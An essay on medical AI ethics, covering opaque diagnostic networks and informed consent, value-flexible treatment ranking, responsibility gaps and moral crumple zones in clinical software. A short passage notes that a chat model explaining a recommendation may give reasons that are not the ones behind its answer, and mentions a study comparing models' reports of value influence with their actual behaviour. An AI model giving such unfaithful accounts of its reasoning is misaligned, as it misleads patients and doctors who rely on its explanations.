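A doctor who meets the obligation in the second premise therefore cannot give the explanation that the fourth requires. In their example, a network that surpasses every human expert estimates that a woman called Mary has a 92% risk of an aggressive breast cancer. It has found patterns across hundreds of variables that no scientist can explain. Her doctor accepts the figure but, when Mary asks why her risk is so high, can only reply that the network is usually right. In a second version, the network ranks treatments by their likelihood of success and puts the removal of both breasts first. Mary would much rather have hormone treatment,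 and nobody can tell her why it ranks so low.

The first premise is an assumption about the future. Bjerring and Busch cite a study of eye scans in which a network made errors in 5.5% of referrals, while the two best specialists made errors in 6.7% and 6.8%. They note that such gaps narrowed considerably when doctors could also use the patient's history and notes. Their argument depends on the system having at least as much relevant information as the doctor, which is easier to imagine for a scan than for a conversation about treatment.

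The second premise is sound for the 92% figure but not for the surgery. The doctor is obliged to believe the better source on the facts, but whether a treatment succeeds isn't a factual question until somebody defines "success". If it means being alive in five years, the network's prediction that surgery is most likely to achieve it may be correct, but this doesn't make surgery the right choice for Mary. Ezio Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, similarly objects to critics who don't distinguish evidence-based advice from decision-making. Bjerring and Busch accept that Mary and her doctor can reject a recommendation that conflicts with her values. They attribute the conflict to the missing explanation, not to any disregard for what she wants.

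Alex John London raises the main objection to the third premise, which is that ordinary medicine is opaque too. Doctors prescribe drugs that work for unknown reasons. Bjerring and Busch reply that a doctor can still tell the patient who took part in the drug's trials and how they fared, whereas a network might rely on a combination of education, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy that would make no sense to anyone. But trial results don't explain why a drug should work for Mary, and a hospital could give her the same kind of information about the network, such as how many women of her age it was tested on and how often it was right about them.

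The fourth premise combines two demands, rational choice and shared deliberation, which are easier to assess separately. If an informed choice only has to be rational, Mary may not need an explanation, because the threshold formula uses a probability and a set of weights, and she can supply the weights herself. But she could learn from an explanation that the network had missed something about her, or that part of her risk came from a habit she could change. An explanation would also let her discuss the result with her doctor instead of just receiving it. Bjerring and Busch are therefore more convincing about shared deliberation than about rational choice. They also acknowledge evidence that cancer patients differ in how much they want to take part in such decisions.

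A chat model would change the argument, because it could answer Mary's question at length and in plain language. This helps if it cites evidence that she and her doctor can check, such as a trial comparing the two treatments. But the reasons it gives may not be the ones behind its answer. Mary could then think she understood her risk when she didn't, and her doctor's care would only appear patient-centred.

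Chat models also threaten the part of patient-centred care that Bjerring and Busch thought was safe. They assumed that a doctor would mediate between the system and the patient and talk to her about her values, and they set aside systems that advise patients directly. A patient at home who asks a chat model about a biopsy has no doctor in that role. The advice she gets will reflect whatever value weights the model applies, unless she asks about them or states her own.

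### Putting the patient's values into the system

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, proposes that systems should be "value-flexible", so that their recommendations respond to each patient's values and goals. She contrasts this with IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments mainly by how long patients survived without disease, whatever a particular patient wanted. She fears a return to paternalism if the values behind such rankings are fixed and hidden, with the computer in the doctor's old role.

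An invented comparison shows how a value-flexible system could work. Of every 100 women who have surgery, 85 are alive after five years and 60 have lasting side effects. Of every 100 who have hormone treatment, 78 are alive and 10 have lasting side effects. The patient says how bad a lasting side effect would be compared with death:

| A lasting side effect counts as | Total harm of surgery | Total harm of hormone treatment | Ranked first |
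|---|---|---|---|
| one-twentieth of a death | 15 + 3 = 18 | 22 + 0.5 = 22.5 | Surgery |
| one-fifth of a death | 15 + 12 = 27 | 22 + 2 = 24 | Hormone treatment |

The ranking changes at the point where the patient considers the side effect about one-seventh as bad as death. A system that showed her this threshold would be more useful than one that showed only its first choice, because she may find it easier to say whether the side effect is above or below it than to give an exact number.

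The hard part is finding out the patient's values. Yu and colleagues describe several methods. In the standard gamble, the patient chooses between living for some years in poor health and taking a gamble that offers full health but carries some risk of death. The interviewer varies the risk until the patient has no preference, and that risk shows how bad she thinks the poor health is. In a time trade-off, she says how many years of life she would give up to be healthy. These methods take time, and the answers can depend on how the interviewer frames the question. Surveys are quicker but give a group's average values, which may differ from the patient's. She may also have no settled view until she has discussed the decision with someone.

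McDougall argues that the patient's values should shape the system's ranking from the start, whereas Bjerring and Busch suggest that it may be enough to discuss them once the ranking has been produced. McDougall has a point, because an option at the bottom of a list already looks like a mistake, and a doctor who recommends it has to argue against the ranking. Instead of producing a value-flexible ranking, however, the system could give only the probabilities of survival and side effects and leave the patient and doctor to weigh them. This is simpler and hides less, although a patient facing six treatments with several side effects each might want help with the weighing.

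A patient can tell a chat model her values in a sentence, but she can't assume that this will affect its answer. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) suggests a way to check. It tests four models on the same clinical cases with and without a statement from the patient, such as one saying that quality of life matters more to her than living longer. It also asks each model to report whether the patient's values influenced its recommendation. A hospital could compare those reports with how much the recommendations changed.

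None of this fully removes the developer's values, because someone still chooses which outcomes the system predicts and which treatments it lists. A patient who cares most about being able to swallow can't give that any weight if the system has no data on it. Kohane, the lawyer Susan Wolf and others have proposed labels that show which priorities are built into a clinical AI tool, according to the University of Minnesota Consortium's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* With such a label, the doctor would at least know what to ask the patient about.

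### When nobody could have known better

Different people may choose the weights, rely on the output and sign the decision, so it can be hard to say who is responsible when the decision goes wrong. It is usually fair to blame someone for a harm only if she had some control over it and could have known that it might happen. A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and nobody meets these conditions.

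Suppose a manufacturer tests its screening software properly, a hospital tests it again on its own scans, and a radiologist follows a sensible policy for using it. The software still misses a woman's cancer because she has a rare combination of an implant and a scar that no test included. The cancer grows for two years even though everyone acted reasonably.

Medicine already has harms like this, such as a patient's death from a drug reaction that no trial could have detected, which people can call a tragedy without blaming anyone. The responsibility gap is more troubling with opaque software because it is harder to tell a blameless accident from negligence. When a radiologist misses a cancer, a colleague can look at the scan and judge whether a competent reader would have seen it. The developers of a classifier that misses one may be unable to say whether the cause was bad luck or a weakness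 in the training data that they should have found. Good records of the tests and updates would narrow the gap, even if nobody could explain the error.

### The person nearest the accident

People can also close a responsibility gap wrongly, by blaming whoever was closest. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system she had only limited control over. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the people behind it at the expense of the nearest operator.

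One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on another instrument, whose reading suggested there was plenty. They concluded that too much water was flowing and switched off the backup pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But other people had designed the control room, and managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe whose blockage began the accident.

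Famous accidents can show how blame shifts to operators but not how often it does. Blame can shift in the same way to a radiologist who has ten seconds for each alert and whose manager disapproves when she rejects one. If a cancer goes undetected, the hospital and the manufacturer can both point to her signature. Giving her the final decision would then have made no difference to the patient and would have moved the blame to the person least able to prevent the error.

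### Who answers for what

Being liable for a decision is different from being able to give reasons for it. Liability means that the law can make someone pay compensation or accept a penalty. A hospital could agree to compensate every woman whose cancer its software missed, without anybody being at fault. That would leave no gap in liability, but a woman who asked why her cancer was missed might still get no answer. Conversely, a radiologist may be able to explain exactly why she rejected an alert, and her reasons may be so good that nobody should penalise her for being wrong.

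Using a machine doesn't by itself make a person less responsible. Gubka, Mindt and Schneider (2025), in *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing*, argue that researchers who outsource intellectual work to AI enhancements remain fully responsible for mistakes in the final product, though those who designed and sold the enhancement may sometimes share responsibility. This is reasonable for a researcher who chooses the tool and can check the result, but less so for a radiologist whose employer chose the tool and told her to follow it.

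The partner model and the authority model divide this responsibility differently:

| | Partner model | Authority model |
|---|---|---|
| User | How she weighed the output against her other evidence | Whether she followed the policy and noticed when it didn't apply |
| Institution | Whether she had the time, training and freedom to disagree | Choosing the system, setting the threshold and monitoring the results |
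| Developer | The accuracy of its claims and warnings about the system | The same, and any weights built into the verdict |

A radiologist sees only a fold of tissue on a woman's scan but accepts the software's alert, and a biopsy finds nothing. On the partner model, the radiologist should be able to explain why she thought the region was worth investigating. On the authority model, she can say only that the software is more reliable than she is and that nothing about this scan suggested an exception. The hospital then has to explain why it trusted the software and why it considers the software's rate of false alarms acceptable.

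The authority model therefore moves most of the responsibility to people who never see the patient. This is fair only if those people accept it. A hospital that tells its staff to follow the software and then disciplines a radiologist for doing so is assigning blame under the partner model for a decision made under the authority model.

Developers are in a similar position when they describe their product as mere decision support. If a system outputs "treat" without the probability, the developer has made part of the decision and should be able to justify the weights. A developer that supplies a well-tested probability and leaves the threshold to the hospital can more plausibly claim that somebody else is responsible for the recommendation.

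### Whether responsibility justifies a human's final say

Many people think a human should have the last word in serious matters because somebody has to be responsible. This argument is different from the claim that human review catches errors, a benefit that would show up in the results. The argument from responsibility has to hold even when human review makes the results worse.

Suppose 60 of 10,000 women screened have cancer. The software alone would find 54 of the cancers. Radiologists with the power to overrule it would find 51, with the same number of false alarms. The hospital keeps the radiologists in charge so that someone is responsible for each decision.

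The strongest objection to the hospital's policy comes from the other three women. Their cancers went undetected so that a person would answer for the decision, and it is hard to see why they should accept that, since having someone to blame would not have protected them. Someone could still have answered for the decision if the hospital had taken responsibility for the software. Its managers chose the system, can afford to compensate patients and can change the policy, while a radiologist can do none of this. If the managers are unwilling to answer for the software, that is a reason not to use it rather than a reason to give a radiologist the final decision.

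The best argument for human decisions rests on what a person is owed when others exercise power over her. A patient facing detention in a psychiatric hospital can plead with a human who listens, may be persuaded and will have to live with the decision. If a machine decided and the hospital answered for its average results, nobody would have taken responsibility for detaining this particular patient. A defender of human decisions can say that having a person who listens and takes responsibility is worth some loss of accuracy, because the patient can reasonably demand more than a process that is right on average. Kempt and Nagel draw on a similar idea when they insist that a doctor must be able to take responsibility for a diagnosis.

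This defence is much stronger for detention than for screening. Whether to detain someone depends partly on how much her freedom matters compared with her safety, so a machine's accuracy in predicting harm can't show that its decision would be better. Whether a scan shows cancer doesn't depend on anyone's values, and the woman can still discuss the biopsy with a doctor if software reads the images. In screening, the need for a responsible person is a reason to involve a human in deciding what to do about the result, but a weak reason to let a less accurate human reader overrule the software.

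Some women might still prefer a human reader, even knowing that a human would miss more cancers. Bjerring and Busch mention Ploug and Holm's proposal that patients should have a right to withdraw from AI-assisted diagnosis and treatment. Under such a rule, a woman could accept the extra risk to have a person decide, and the hospital would not need to impose that risk on other women.
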